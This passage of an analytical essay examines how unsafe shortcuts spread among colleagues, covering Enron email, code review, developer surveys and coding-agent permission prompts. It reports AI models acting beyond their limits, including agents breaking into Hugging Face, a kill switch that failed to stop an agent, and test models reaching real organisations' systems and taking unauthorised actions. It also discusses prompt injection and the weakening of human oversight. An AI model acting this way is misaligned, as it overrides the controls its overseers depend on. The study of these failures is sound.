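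The London and Dallas studies differ in their design, their setting and how they measure contact between colleagues, and any of these could explain their conflicting results. The measure of contact seems the most likely explanation. People who share a manager for months have time to learn what the group tolerates, while officers who meet at a call may exchange a few words and not see each other again for weeks. Manski warned that a researcher can't identify group influence without knowing who belongs to whose group, and neither a shared manager nor a shared call necessarily identifies the colleagues whose opinion an officer cares about.

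The outcomes also differ, because the London data included allegations while the Dallas data included only offences that led to disciplinary action. An officer who sees a colleague punished may decide to be more careful, which could hide some imitation or even outweigh it. Differences between the two forces may also matter, but we can't tell from only one city of each kind. The Dallas data are public, so someone could at least recalculate exposure from colleagues' whole disciplinary records and check whether the result is still null.

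The Dallas study is weak evidence against lasting influence between close colleagues. It is somewhat better evidence that a brief encounter with a misbehaving colleague has little effect, although that finding is also quite uncertain.

### Email about corrupt projects at Enron

Disciplinary files record an offence but not the conversations that led to it. Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, left a large archive of employees' email. Researchers have used it to work out who outranked whom, and Brandy Aven's *The Paradox of Corrupt Networks* (2015) uses it to compare corrupt projects with legitimate ones.

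People who conspire have to share information without attracting attention. Aven looked at transitive communication, in which two people who each exchange messages with a third also write to each other. In the nine-person team, the four training engineers are all in contact with one another, so their communication is transitive. Communication among D, E and F is not transitive, because D and F both talk to E but not to each other.

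Corrupt and legitimate projects had similar levels of transitive communication at the start. But Science News, reporting on an earlier presentation of Aven's work, described the email about illicit dealings as a sparse hub-and-spoke network, in which messages pass through a few central people. Some employees worked on both kinds of project and communicated differently depending on which one they were discussing, so personality is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

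The study probably compared only six projects, though. *Erratum* (2018), a correction to the article, changes the average project size from 340.286 members to 397, which fits a total of 2,382 members divided first by seven and then by six. According to the correction, the largest corrupt project had 171 members and the smallest legitimate one had 264, so size could account for some of the difference in how people communicated. Email also leaves out anything the participants were careful to say only in person.

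If secrecy does produce hub-and-spoke networks, it would slow the spread of any practice that people adopt only after seeing several colleagues do it, because someone on a spoke sees the hub and few others. The person at the hub would also look important on a map of contacts, but may be there to control who knows about the scheme, not to recruit.

### What an AI company's files would leave out

The advisers' offences harmed customers who had reason to complain, and the Dallas offences broke written rules. Many unsafe shortcuts in AI development neither harm such customers nor break written rules, so personnel files may not record them even if they are common. A search for disciplinary offences would have missed NASA's waivers for the same reason. An engineer who cuts a safety evaluation in half, for example, may be doing what a manager asked.

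Personnel records can also become less accurate as a shortcut spreads, because colleagues who come to think it normal may report it less often. Suppose two of ten engineers each skip one review a month and colleagues report half of these cases, which adds one entry a month to the records. If eight engineers later do the same but colleagues report only one case in ten, the records gain 0.8 entries a month. They would show a slight improvement even though the number of skipped reviews had quadrupled.

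The difference in punishment makes it hard to predict whether AI shortcuts would spread more or less easily than the misconduct in these studies. Engineers who expect no penalty don't need the secrecy used at Enron and can describe a shortcut openly in the company chat, where hundreds may read about it. They will also never see a colleague punished for it. But an adviser who learns to overcharge clients may earn more immediately, while an engineer who skips a test may save only an afternoon. The 37% increase among advisers shouldn't be used to estimate how much AI shortcuts would spread.

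The merger study's method applies to AI teams better than its numerical estimate does. When an AI company combines some of its teams, a researcher could take engineers from the same original team and compare those whose new colleagues habitually skip a test with those whose new colleagues don't. The researcher would need a record of what everyone did before the change, whether or not it broke a rule. It would also matter who decided on the reorganisation, because if a manager puts hurried engineers together on an urgent product, their habits could be alike without having spread between them, as with friends who choose each other.

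Such a study might need far fewer people than the research on advisers. A simple comparison needs about 7,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 37% increase in something that only 1.8% of people do. If 30% of engineers already skip the test, detecting the same relative increase would take about 290 people in each group. Both numbers assume that people act independently. Colleagues may influence one another, so the real study would have to be larger and include many separate teams.

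## Records, interviews and surveys from software and AI teams

Software companies already keep many of the records needed to study how unsafe practices spread. Their tools log who reviewed whose code, who messaged whom and, more recently, which commands engineers let AI agents run. These logs record contact between colleagues but contain little about what they learned from each other. Interviews and surveys can fill part of that gap, although people don't always know, or admit, where they picked up a habit.

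### How far code review could carry a shortcut

Code review can spread norms as well as catch bugs. In a 2018 interview study, Google employees described it as a way to teach one another and maintain norms, such as how to format code, according to *The upper bound of information diffusion in code review* (Dorner, Mendez and colleagues, 2023). To find out how far and how fast information could travel this way, Dorner and colleagues took four weeks of records each from Microsoft, the music-streaming company Spotify, and Trivago, a German hotel-search firm. The records date from late 2019 and early 2020, before pandemic rules changed how people worked.

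They then simulated how a piece of information would spread from each person in turn. In the simulation, everyone in a review tells the others everything they know and remembers everything they hear.

| | Trivago | Spotify | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in code reviews | 364 | 1,730 | 37,103 |
| Reviews in four weeks | 2,442 | 22,504 | 309,740 |
| Median number of people reached | 266 | 1,260 | 11,645 |
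| Most people reached from one person | 310 | 1,472 | 26,216 |
| Median length of shortest route, in reviews | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Median time by fastest route | 5 days | under 7 days | over 14 days |

The median person could reach over 70% of the network at Trivago and Spotify, but only about 30% at Microsoft. The paper's abstract gives a median of fewer than five reviews and less than five days, which doesn't fit the Microsoft results.

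The simulation takes the order of events into account. Suppose that in the nine-person team, D and E review a change together on Monday, and E and F review another on Wednesday. News can pass from D to F through E, but not from F to D, because Monday's review is over before E hears anything from F. An ordinary map of ties leaves out the order, so both routes would appear possible.

The results are an upper bound because real reviewers, unlike those in the simulation, forget things and rarely mention a shortcut when reviewing unrelated code. If each person on a route had a 50% chance of passing the shortcut on, it would get through a given three-review route 12.5% of the time and a given eight-review route only 0.4% of the time. Other routes between the same people would raise the chance of it getting through, but probably not to 100%. Some very busy accounts may also inflate the reach at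 Microsoft. Dorner and colleagues removed the bots they could identify, but 14 of the remaining accounts each took part in more than 500 reviews, including one that took part in 8,249, or about 50 per working hour.

The bound applies only to what could spread through code review in four weeks. The simulation leaves out other ways an engineer can learn of a shortcut, such as hearing about it in the company chat or finding an old review in which somebody approved it. It also does not model the decision to use a shortcut. Because it treats one contact as enough for transmission, it would overstate the spread of a complex contagion, which requires contact with several sources.

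Reach also varies widely between people, which the medians don't show. Even assuming perfect memory and constant communication, about 30% of Microsoft's reviewers could reach fewer than 808 others, while the maximum was 26,216. At a very large company, code review may be mostly a local channel for many engineers.

### Remote work and posters

Communication networks can change when people stop sharing an office. *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Yang, Holtz and colleagues, 2022) analyzed the emails, calendars, messages, calls and working hours of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the US during the first half of 2020. Some had already worked remotely before the pandemic. The paper compared them with colleagues whom the company had just sent home, which helped separate the effects of remote work from those of other changes that spring.

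Yang and colleagues found that company-wide remote work made the communication network more static and siloed, with fewer bridges between distant parts. Staff communicated less in real time and more through messages that people could answer later. Colleagues' remote work affected an employee's communication as well as the employee's own, so someone who kept coming to the office could still lose contact with other groups.

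Fewer bridges should slow the spread of both shortcuts and warnings, because a team that rarely hears from others may be slow to pick up their bad habits and slow to learn that its own habits look strange to them. Yang and colleagues measured contact but didn't follow any particular practice, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

Some practices spread without any conversation. Google has put up posters about testing for its developers, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied these posters in 2019. A poster can reach people who have no tie to its author. If two friends in the same building start using a new testing tool in the same week, they may have talked about it or just seen the same poster. A researcher who has only their messages could easily mistake the poster's effect for a peer effect.

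A company could use this to measure how strongly practices spread between its engineers, without encouraging anyone to do anything unsafe. It could put up a poster about a testing tool in a randomly chosen half of its buildings, then track which engineers in the other half start using the tool. Some of those engineers would happen to have more of their outside contacts in the buildings with posters. If they took up the tool more often than engineers who had the same number of outside contacts but fewer in those buildings, people had probably passed it on.

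### Taking up a safe practice and dropping one

In 2014, Xiao, Witschey and Murphy-Hill studied how security tools spread among developers through their colleagues. I doubt that developers drop security tools by the same routes, mainly because dropping a tool requires so little information.

Developers have to hear about a new tool before they can adopt it, but they can stop running a slow test without learning anything new. Many engineers can therefore drop the same practice independently. If each has a 5% chance per month of giving up a certain check without being influenced by anyone else, about 46% will have given it up after a year. A researcher looking for spread would have to distinguish it from this background rate. For a new tool, the background rate is close to zero, so it is much easier to identify contact with a user as a cause.

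Dropping a practice is also harder for colleagues to see than adopting one. An engineer who starts using a security scanner may mention it, ask for help with it or attach its results to a code change, while one who stops may leave no sign. Companies advertise the tools they want people to use, but few would recommend skipping a scan. A colleague, however, can reassure an engineer that skipping it is acceptable, which matters most when the engineer fears blame.

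Some shortcuts are exceptions because they need know-how, such as the name of a setting that disables a check, and these should spread more like tools. Engineers can also learn lower standards from messy code, without contact with another person, as the developers in the technical-debt experiment did. A company that logs when each engineer switches a scanner on and off could directly compare what leads to each. If engineers mostly switch it on after contact with a colleague who uses it but switch it off in the week before a deadline, the colleagues who spread the scanner would be the wrong people to ask for help in keeping it in use.

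### What people who build AI systems report

In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied developers who build products on AI models trained by others. They interviewed 18 developers, surveyed 86 others and classified 874 cases from a public database of AI incidents. Developers expressed considerable concern about safety. For example, 97% of survey respondents rated safety risks in the data they use to adapt a model as very or extremely important.

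Their practice looked less consistent. Only five of the 18 interviewees described checking information about a model's safety before using it, and three described examining the contents of datasets. Fourteen tested their models for safety, but their methods ranged from automated evaluation to trying a few randomly chosen questions. In the survey, developers gave their lowest score to collecting users' feedback about safety, and 12.8% said they never did it.

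It looks as if engineers skip tests they think matter, but the study can't show that directly. The interviewees and the survey respondents were different people, and an interviewee who didn't mention a check may still have done it. The survey's scale for practices ran from not doing something to treating it as a critical task, so it mixes how often people do something with how much they care about it. Gao and colleagues got 13 of their interviews by contacting 667 users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the other five through their own contacts. People who agree to spend an hour discussing the risks of their products are probably more careful than most.

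Interviewees did describe one way a skipped test can affect many teams. Eight relied on the companies that supply models and workflows to follow good safety practice, and four relied on external resources, such as popular models and libraries, for quality. If a supplier shortens its evaluation, these teams use a less thoroughly tested product without knowing it. A model's popularity may then reassure the next team, even though all its users may be relying on the same short evaluation.

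The survey also points to causes other than copying. Respondents generally agreed that they lacked staff, time and money for safety work, and that documentation was poor. Gao and colleagues also cite Nahar and colleagues (2022), who found problems with communication, documentation, engineering and process among the different professions that build AI systems together. Suppose a data scientist knows that an evaluation covers only English, but the software engineer who ships the product abroad doesn't. The engineer then leaves out a safety step unknowingly, which can happen even if no norm of skipping tests has spread.

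One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees described asking the legal or compliance team about sensitive data: "if they say no, I just stop." That team needs only one tie to the developer because it can forbid things. Staff who promote AI ethics often lack that power. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023), a qualitative study of these workers, found that companies had ethics policies but did not consistently put them into practice. The workers had to rely on personal influence and charisma in organisations that put products and performance metrics first.

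This makes ethics workers' position in the informal network unusually important. An ethics worker with few allies may achieve very little, especially if the check they want is so burdensome that it spreads only by complex contagion, where people adopt a practice only after several of their contacts have. If the check depends on one person's charisma, it may not last long after that person leaves.

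Ethics workers also took on high personal risk by pressing their case, and Ali and colleagues suggest that this risk may be particularly acute for people from marginalised backgrounds. So silence in a meeting is poor evidence that everyone accepts a shortcut. Some may object but think it too risky to say so, and a newcomer could mistake their silence for approval. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) titled their study of what software engineers feel they can do about ethical concerns *It's about power*. A survey on raising concerns should therefore include a question about what happened to the last colleague who objected, as well as one about whether respondents would object themselves.

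AI tools are changing some of these ties between colleagues. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025), which makes the AI system Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Many said they now went to Claude first with questions they would once have asked a colleague. One employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions went to Claude, and a senior engineer regretted that junior staff came by less often. About half reported no change in how their team worked together. The answers weren't anonymous, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to take part, so these proportions may not hold across the company.

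Junior staff who ask fewer questions have fewer chances to hear which tests their seniors skip, but also fewer chances to hear why a tedious test exists, which an experienced colleague might mention unprompted.

### Letting a coding agent work unattended

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user to approve each action. Users could write rules that approved certain commands automatically, or turn off all the prompts. Turning them off is an unsafe shortcut, though how much risk it adds depends on how carefully the user was reading them.

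The security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that the AI industry is normalizing deviance in Vaughan's sense. Willison (2025) quotes the core of his essay in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Language models don't reliably follow instructions, particularly if an attacker has hidden other instructions in something the model reads (prompt injection). Companies nevertheless let the models' output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they relax or drop human oversight and come to mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. *Normalization of deviance* (Luu, 2015) makes a similar case about software companies in general, drawing on anecdotes from Luu's own career.

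Rehberger is right that an uneventful record is weak evidence, but the comparison with NASA is loose. NASA's engineers wrote down why they accepted the damage they saw, while a programmer approving a hundredth command has usually seen no damage and writes nothing down. The programmer seems more like the workers in Sedlar and colleagues' review who stopped responding to alarms. Rehberger's argument explains how oversight might lapse, but finding out whether it has requires usage data.

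Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they seem to read some requests more closely than others. The 97% figure alone doesn't show carelessness. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user who objected to nothing else would approve 99.9%.

In June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without an approval prompt. Nearly all of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

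Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding their review to the classifier would have stopped few additional commands.

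The testers had no code of their own to lose, so programmers at work may be more alert. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Even if programmers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who let the agent work without approving each step are therefore no longer departing from the standard. The company has offered evidence that little safety is lost, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells a product that gets more done when nobody interrupts it.

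Its evidence from real use is weaker than the experiment. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so they might have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Auto mode looks better than approving commands out of habit, but the comparison doesn't show that it is better than a person who reads each command carefully.

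### Experience or colleagues

People become more likely to approve all of an AI agent's actions automatically as they use it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Anthropic describes this as a gradual build-up of trust. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they have moved from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

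The interruptions are only mildly reassuring. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive. Someone who interrupts to change a design isn't necessarily watching for commands that could delete a database.

It may also be that few individuals changed their habits. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been different from the start. For example, if three-quarters of new users were occasional users who approved everything automatically in a constant 12% of sessions, and the rest were heavy users who did so in a constant 42%, the rate for new users as a group would be 19.5%. If only the heavy users reached 750 sessions, the rate at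 that point would be 42%, even though nobody's habits had changed.

If people did change, they may have learned from their own experience. Some staff whom Anthropic interviewed in 2025 said they started with simple tasks and delegated more as the results remained good. One compared this to using Google Maps first for unfamiliar routes and later for the daily commute. Growing trust can also be reasonable. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

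The experiment with paid testers suggests that people can become less vigilant even without following colleagues' example. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were strangers working in a test environment, so they had no team norm to copy. The drop might partly reflect differences between testers who saw many prompts and those who saw few, but fatigue seems a likely explanation.

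None of this rules out spread between colleagues. The curve shows how behaviour varies with a user's own experience and doesn't measure what the user's colleagues were doing. Someone with 750 sessions has also had more weeks to watch teammates let the agent run, so copying would produce the same rising curve. Staff may also push one another to rely on the tool. One Anthropic employee disliked that the usual response to a question had become "have you asked Claude?"

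Managers can change the habit faster than experience or colleagues' example can. Anthropic reports that Garner Health, a customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees through a central setting. Gusto, another customer, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing engineers towards switching off the checks entirely. At both companies, knowing who talks to whom would explain little of what followed.

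New employees offer a better test. A researcher could compare people who do similar work and are equally new to the agent, but who join teams that differ in whether they approve each command. Experience with the agent couldn't explain a difference in their first few sessions, because they would have hardly any. The researcher would still have to check whether the team had given them a ready-made settings file, which would spread the shortcut without anyone copying a colleague. The data should come from before August 2026, because Anthropic's new default changed many teams' habits at once.

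## Case reports from AI companies

Logs from a coding agent record what thousands of people did, but not what they told one another about it. Former employees' essays, journalists' interviews and companies' own incident reports provide more evidence of those conversations. They are also harder to use, because they mix undisputed facts with one side's claims and general judgments about a company's culture. Even where the facts are clear, two teams may have adopted the same unsafe practice because they had the same deadline or supplier, not because one team learned it from the other.

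### Four mechanisms and a test

Barkett and colleagues compare the Challenger launch with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2018 and 2019 crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners. They identify four mechanisms behind these disasters and argue that all four are now at work in AI companies.

Production pressure shifts the burden of proof onto people who want to delay a launch, who then have to show that it is unsafe. Prior success gives false assurance, because people treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. At an AI company, each model that passes its tests and causes no visible harm makes it harder to argue for stricter tests on the next one. What Vaughan calls structural secrecy keeps problems from the people with the authority to act on them. At Three Mile Island, operators had got used to handling minor faults informally, without reporting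 them, until the written procedures no longer described how they ran the plant. Finally, independent oversight erodes. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw, and AI companies define, carry out and enforce their own safety policies.

Production pressure and weak oversight act on every team at once, so they could produce the same shortcut in teams that never talk to each other. False assurance can also have a common cause, but colleagues can spread it to each other through stories of launches that went well.

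Barkett and colleagues admit that they can't show normalization is happening. They point to safety researchers who have resigned, companies that have revised their safety policies, and models whose good test results don't guarantee safe behaviour in use, but they concede that all of this would also fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. For example, a company might halve a test suite because it found that half of the questions duplicated the others, or because a rival had announced a launch date, and an outsider who sees only the new policy can't tell which.

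They also rely on Sedlar and colleagues' review, which found similar dynamics in every industry it covered. But that result is unsurprising, because the review searched for papers on normalization.

Their proposed test is to collect successive versions of the companies' safety policies, record what changed in each, and compare the revision dates with the dates of safety findings and competitors' moves. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information and qualify or strengthen the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. If normalization is under way, revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that let a company adjust to its rivals should become more entrenched.

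The policy documents are public, so somebody could compare their revision dates with rivals' launches now, but the results would be hard to interpret. Suppose rivals launch a major model every 45 days, and a researcher treats any revision in the 30 days after a launch as a response to it. Two-thirds of all days fall within that window. A company that ignored its rivals completely would still have at least eight of ten revisions fall within it about 30% of the time, so that result would be weak evidence of a response. A company might also revise its policy for safety reasons after a rival's launch, because the launch shows what models can now do. And the comparison would miss a team that shortens its evaluations while the policy stays the same, or keeps doing the full evaluation after the policy has stopped requiring it.

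In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw six lessons from some of the same disasters, and they think AI developers have yet to learn them. The lessons are that organisations underestimate risks, reward growth and speed over care, constantly rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators and users.

Much of this overlaps with the four mechanisms, but the two papers emphasize different reasons why warnings fail. In structural secrecy, doubts get lost between departments. Kroll and colleagues also describe workplaces where people learn that bad news is unwelcome. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and the risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at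 a loss, which set off the run that brought it down.

A better reporting line would help if doubts get lost before they reach senior leaders, but not if those leaders have heard them and don't want to hear them again. Staff can also teach newcomers to keep quiet, just as they can teach them a shortcut. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating safety culture as something a company can install like an operating system. In experiments, appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent wasn't genuine or the rest of the team saw it as a formality. They argue that a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some real influence over the decision.

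Neither paper studied an AI development team at work, so they are more useful as a list of things to look for in a case than as evidence that those things happen in AI development teams.

### Complaints about speed and security

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches and helped draft the preparedness framework, the company's policy on dangerous model capabilities. In October 2026 he explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to The Indian Express, he argued that the company relies heavily on "iterative deployment", releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. He wants safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation.

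According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, Robinson cited the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He felt he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but found this nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." OpenAI had just paused training for the second time in three months, as Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'*. A defender of the company could treat the pauses as proof that it slows down when it has to, while Robinson could treat them as proof that it waits until something has gone wrong. Barkett and colleagues admit the same ambiguity, and neither side's statement resolves it.

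His positions at the company and the incidents are facts. He also judges that OpenAI takes too little care, and few people were better placed to make that judgement. Iterative deployment is also a named strategy, so an engineer who releases a model early under it may just be doing what management wants, without having picked up anything from colleagues. According to press accounts, the essay is testimony about a condition that everyone at OpenAI shared.

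In November 2026, Reuters published an investigation of OpenAI's security, which NDTV carried. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some staff had been raising concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and had taken them to top executives and the board. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors like Google and Anthropic than about security.

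In the allegation closest to an unsafe shortcut, three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers stress-test new models. They said employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the company didn't always test the changes for security problems. OpenAI answered that it now conducts regular security reviews of its internal tools, invests heavily in security, and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code repositories with strict access controls. This answer describes current practice, so it doesn't settle what happened earlier.

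In the investigation's best-documented event, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October, and prosecutors charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Reuters reports no conviction, and the case isn't evidence about whether his colleagues tested their changes to a sandbox. French-Owen's much friendlier account does independently support one detail from the sources, that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository.

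An untested change to a shared sandbox could weaken it for every team that uses it, through the code alone, like the weak default in a shared testing tool. Reuters doesn't report that any engineer learned to leave out a security test from another engineer. If nobody required the test, changing a tool without one may have been the normal way to work rather than a skipped step. Barkett and colleagues expect this in a young industry, where practices that would be deviant under a mature standard become the standard.

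If the five sources are right, though, executives and directors heard the warnings directly, so structural secrecy is a poor explanation for any failure to act. Incentives explain it better. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." OpenAI also shows signs of learning. One source told Reuters that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. That was the month after the Hugging Face incident, so the move was at least as likely a response to safety information as to competition.

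### Working norms and clear policies

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after an investigation into a suspected leak about the design of its models. All three deny ever sharing confidential information with outsiders.

OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the safety researchers it fired had violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns (Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, adds that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose its specific reasons. The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI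 safe on its own*. They maintained that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and said they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, while it looked into the Hugging Face incident. He says he communicated with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had hired for the work, on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited the pair's use of disappearing messages as a reason for firing them. The company said Signal wasn't an approved channel, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the firings. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Balesni says he sent Greenblatt a policy proposal only after removing company secrets and getting permission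 to discuss it with him.

Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

"Clear policies" and "working norms" could both be accurate descriptions. A company can ban unapproved apps in writing while many of its staff use one and their managers know. Korbak's claim that Silicon Valley regards disappearing messages as good practice and Balesni's understanding that senior people supported his contact with other companies are both about injunctive norms, meaning what people approve of, and neither amounts to written permission. But a policy can also be clear about what counts as secret and unclear about how to talk to an auditor,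 and the researchers say that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along. An outsider would need the text of the policies, the messages, and some record of what managers had allowed before to judge between the two descriptions, and some of that evidence may be unavailable because messages were set to disappear.

Unlike the NASA waivers, which followed the rules though the practice was dangerous, the practice in this case may have been ordinary but against the rules. The two sides also disagree about which behaviour threatened safety. Protecting company secrets is a safety measure if those secrets would help someone build a dangerous model, and an unapproved channel could weaken that protection. The researchers regard close contact with outside experts as a safety measure too, and think the dismissals have weakened it.

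If Korbak and Balesni did share a habit, neither necessarily learned it from the other at OpenAI. They had led a paper together before joining the company, both were in touch with Greenblatt, and the habit may be common throughout the industry. Such conditions make similarity look like a peer effect. Wang's problem with an old email permission wasn't a practice that anyone could copy.

The dismissals may have changed behaviour more than any colleague's example did. Korbak says that people still at OpenAI have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he is in dispute with the company, but it is plausible. If employees don't know whether the offence was using the app, sending disappearing messages or contacting an outsider, they can be sure of staying out of trouble only by avoiding all three. A specific written rule could have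 stopped them using the app without discouraging contact with outsiders. Anthropic has published something closer to such a rule, saying that its employees should share information with METR, apart from categories such as model architectures. The published guidance doesn't show how employees interpret it in practice.

### One contractor and several clients

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that models had reached the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered three cases. All three involved Irregular, an outside firm that runs such tests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say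 if there were more* that OpenAI and Meta also had incidents in Irregular's tests. The OpenAI incident was separate from the Hugging Face break-in.

The companies agree that Anthropic instructed the model that it had no internet access, but that a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. Anthropic says neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic's own monitoring detected it in July. According to Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, the earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dated from April, so at least one connection had gone unnoticed for months.

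Anthropic described the cause as a misunderstanding between itself and its testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), whereas OpenAI described it as a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular's spokesperson told Martin that the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", but would not say whether other clients had been affected.

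That statement is the best evidence that one supplier carried an unsafe configuration to several clients. The number of incidents alone would be much weaker evidence. If Irregular had only three clients and a 5% chance of making this mistake separately for each, all three would be exposed only once in 8,000 times, so a common source would be far more likely. But if it had 20 clients, the chance of at least three separate mistakes would be about 7.5%, which would not be surprising. The total number of clients left exposed, which the company declined to give, would help settle this. If all 20 were exposed, Irregular had probably reused one faulty setup, but if only three were, separate errors would be a serious possibility.

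"The exact same issue" could also mean several things. Irregular may have copied a template that left the internet connection open. Its staff may have repeated the same mistake in each new environment. Or each client may have assumed that Irregular would block internet access while Irregular assumed the client would, which fits Anthropic's word "misunderstanding". Dated configuration files could help distinguish these explanations. A template error should appear in every environment built after a certain date, while the effects of a misunderstanding should vary with what Irregular and each client had agreed.

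In each of these versions, the configuration could have reached both companies through the contractor, without an engineer at Meta learning anything from an engineer at Anthropic. If Anthropic's account is right, this isn't a case of normalization there either, because people can't come to accept a fault they don't know about.

The clients may have come to accept not checking whether the test environment was sealed. They seem to have relied on the contractor to seal it, much as some of the developers Gao and colleagues interviewed relied on their suppliers. Anthropic has since promised more rigorous checks on outside partners' infrastructure and says it is treating the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. The clients would have seen little in earlier test runs to make them check sooner. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found unauthorised access in six. Someone who had read 1,000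 runs at random would have had about a 96% chance of seeing none of the six.

The companies also knowingly ran these tests without safeguards. Anthropic tested its models without the cyber safeguards that come with its released models, a practice it describes as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face incident. Evaluators can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to, so those at different companies could have adopted the practice without copying one another. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that switching off cyber safeguards was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents, but he didn't say which ones.

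Leaving the safeguards off is easier to defend when the environment is sealed. Kroll and colleagues' lesson about safe components applies here, because the team that decides how the model should run and the contractor that builds the environment can each make a reasonable choice based on a false assumption about the other. Others besides Irregular's clients have had this problem. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave one of Anthropic's models internet access without safeguards, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes that case from the misconfigured ones, and because the access was deliberate, a faulty setup at one contractor can't explain it.

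### Who speaks, and after what

Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because they were thoroughly documented. Like Vaughan's single case, they show how the mechanisms operate, not how often they end in failure. The AI cases have the same limitation. If Irregular had left the same machines connected but no model had used the connection, there would probably have been no news story. These reports also omit teams that skip a step without consequences and teams that follow the procedure under the same pressure. Without information on both, nobody can work out how much a shortcut raises the risk, or whether production pressure usually leads to one. Anthropic's review is better than most in this respect because it included uneventful runs, but the company started it only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

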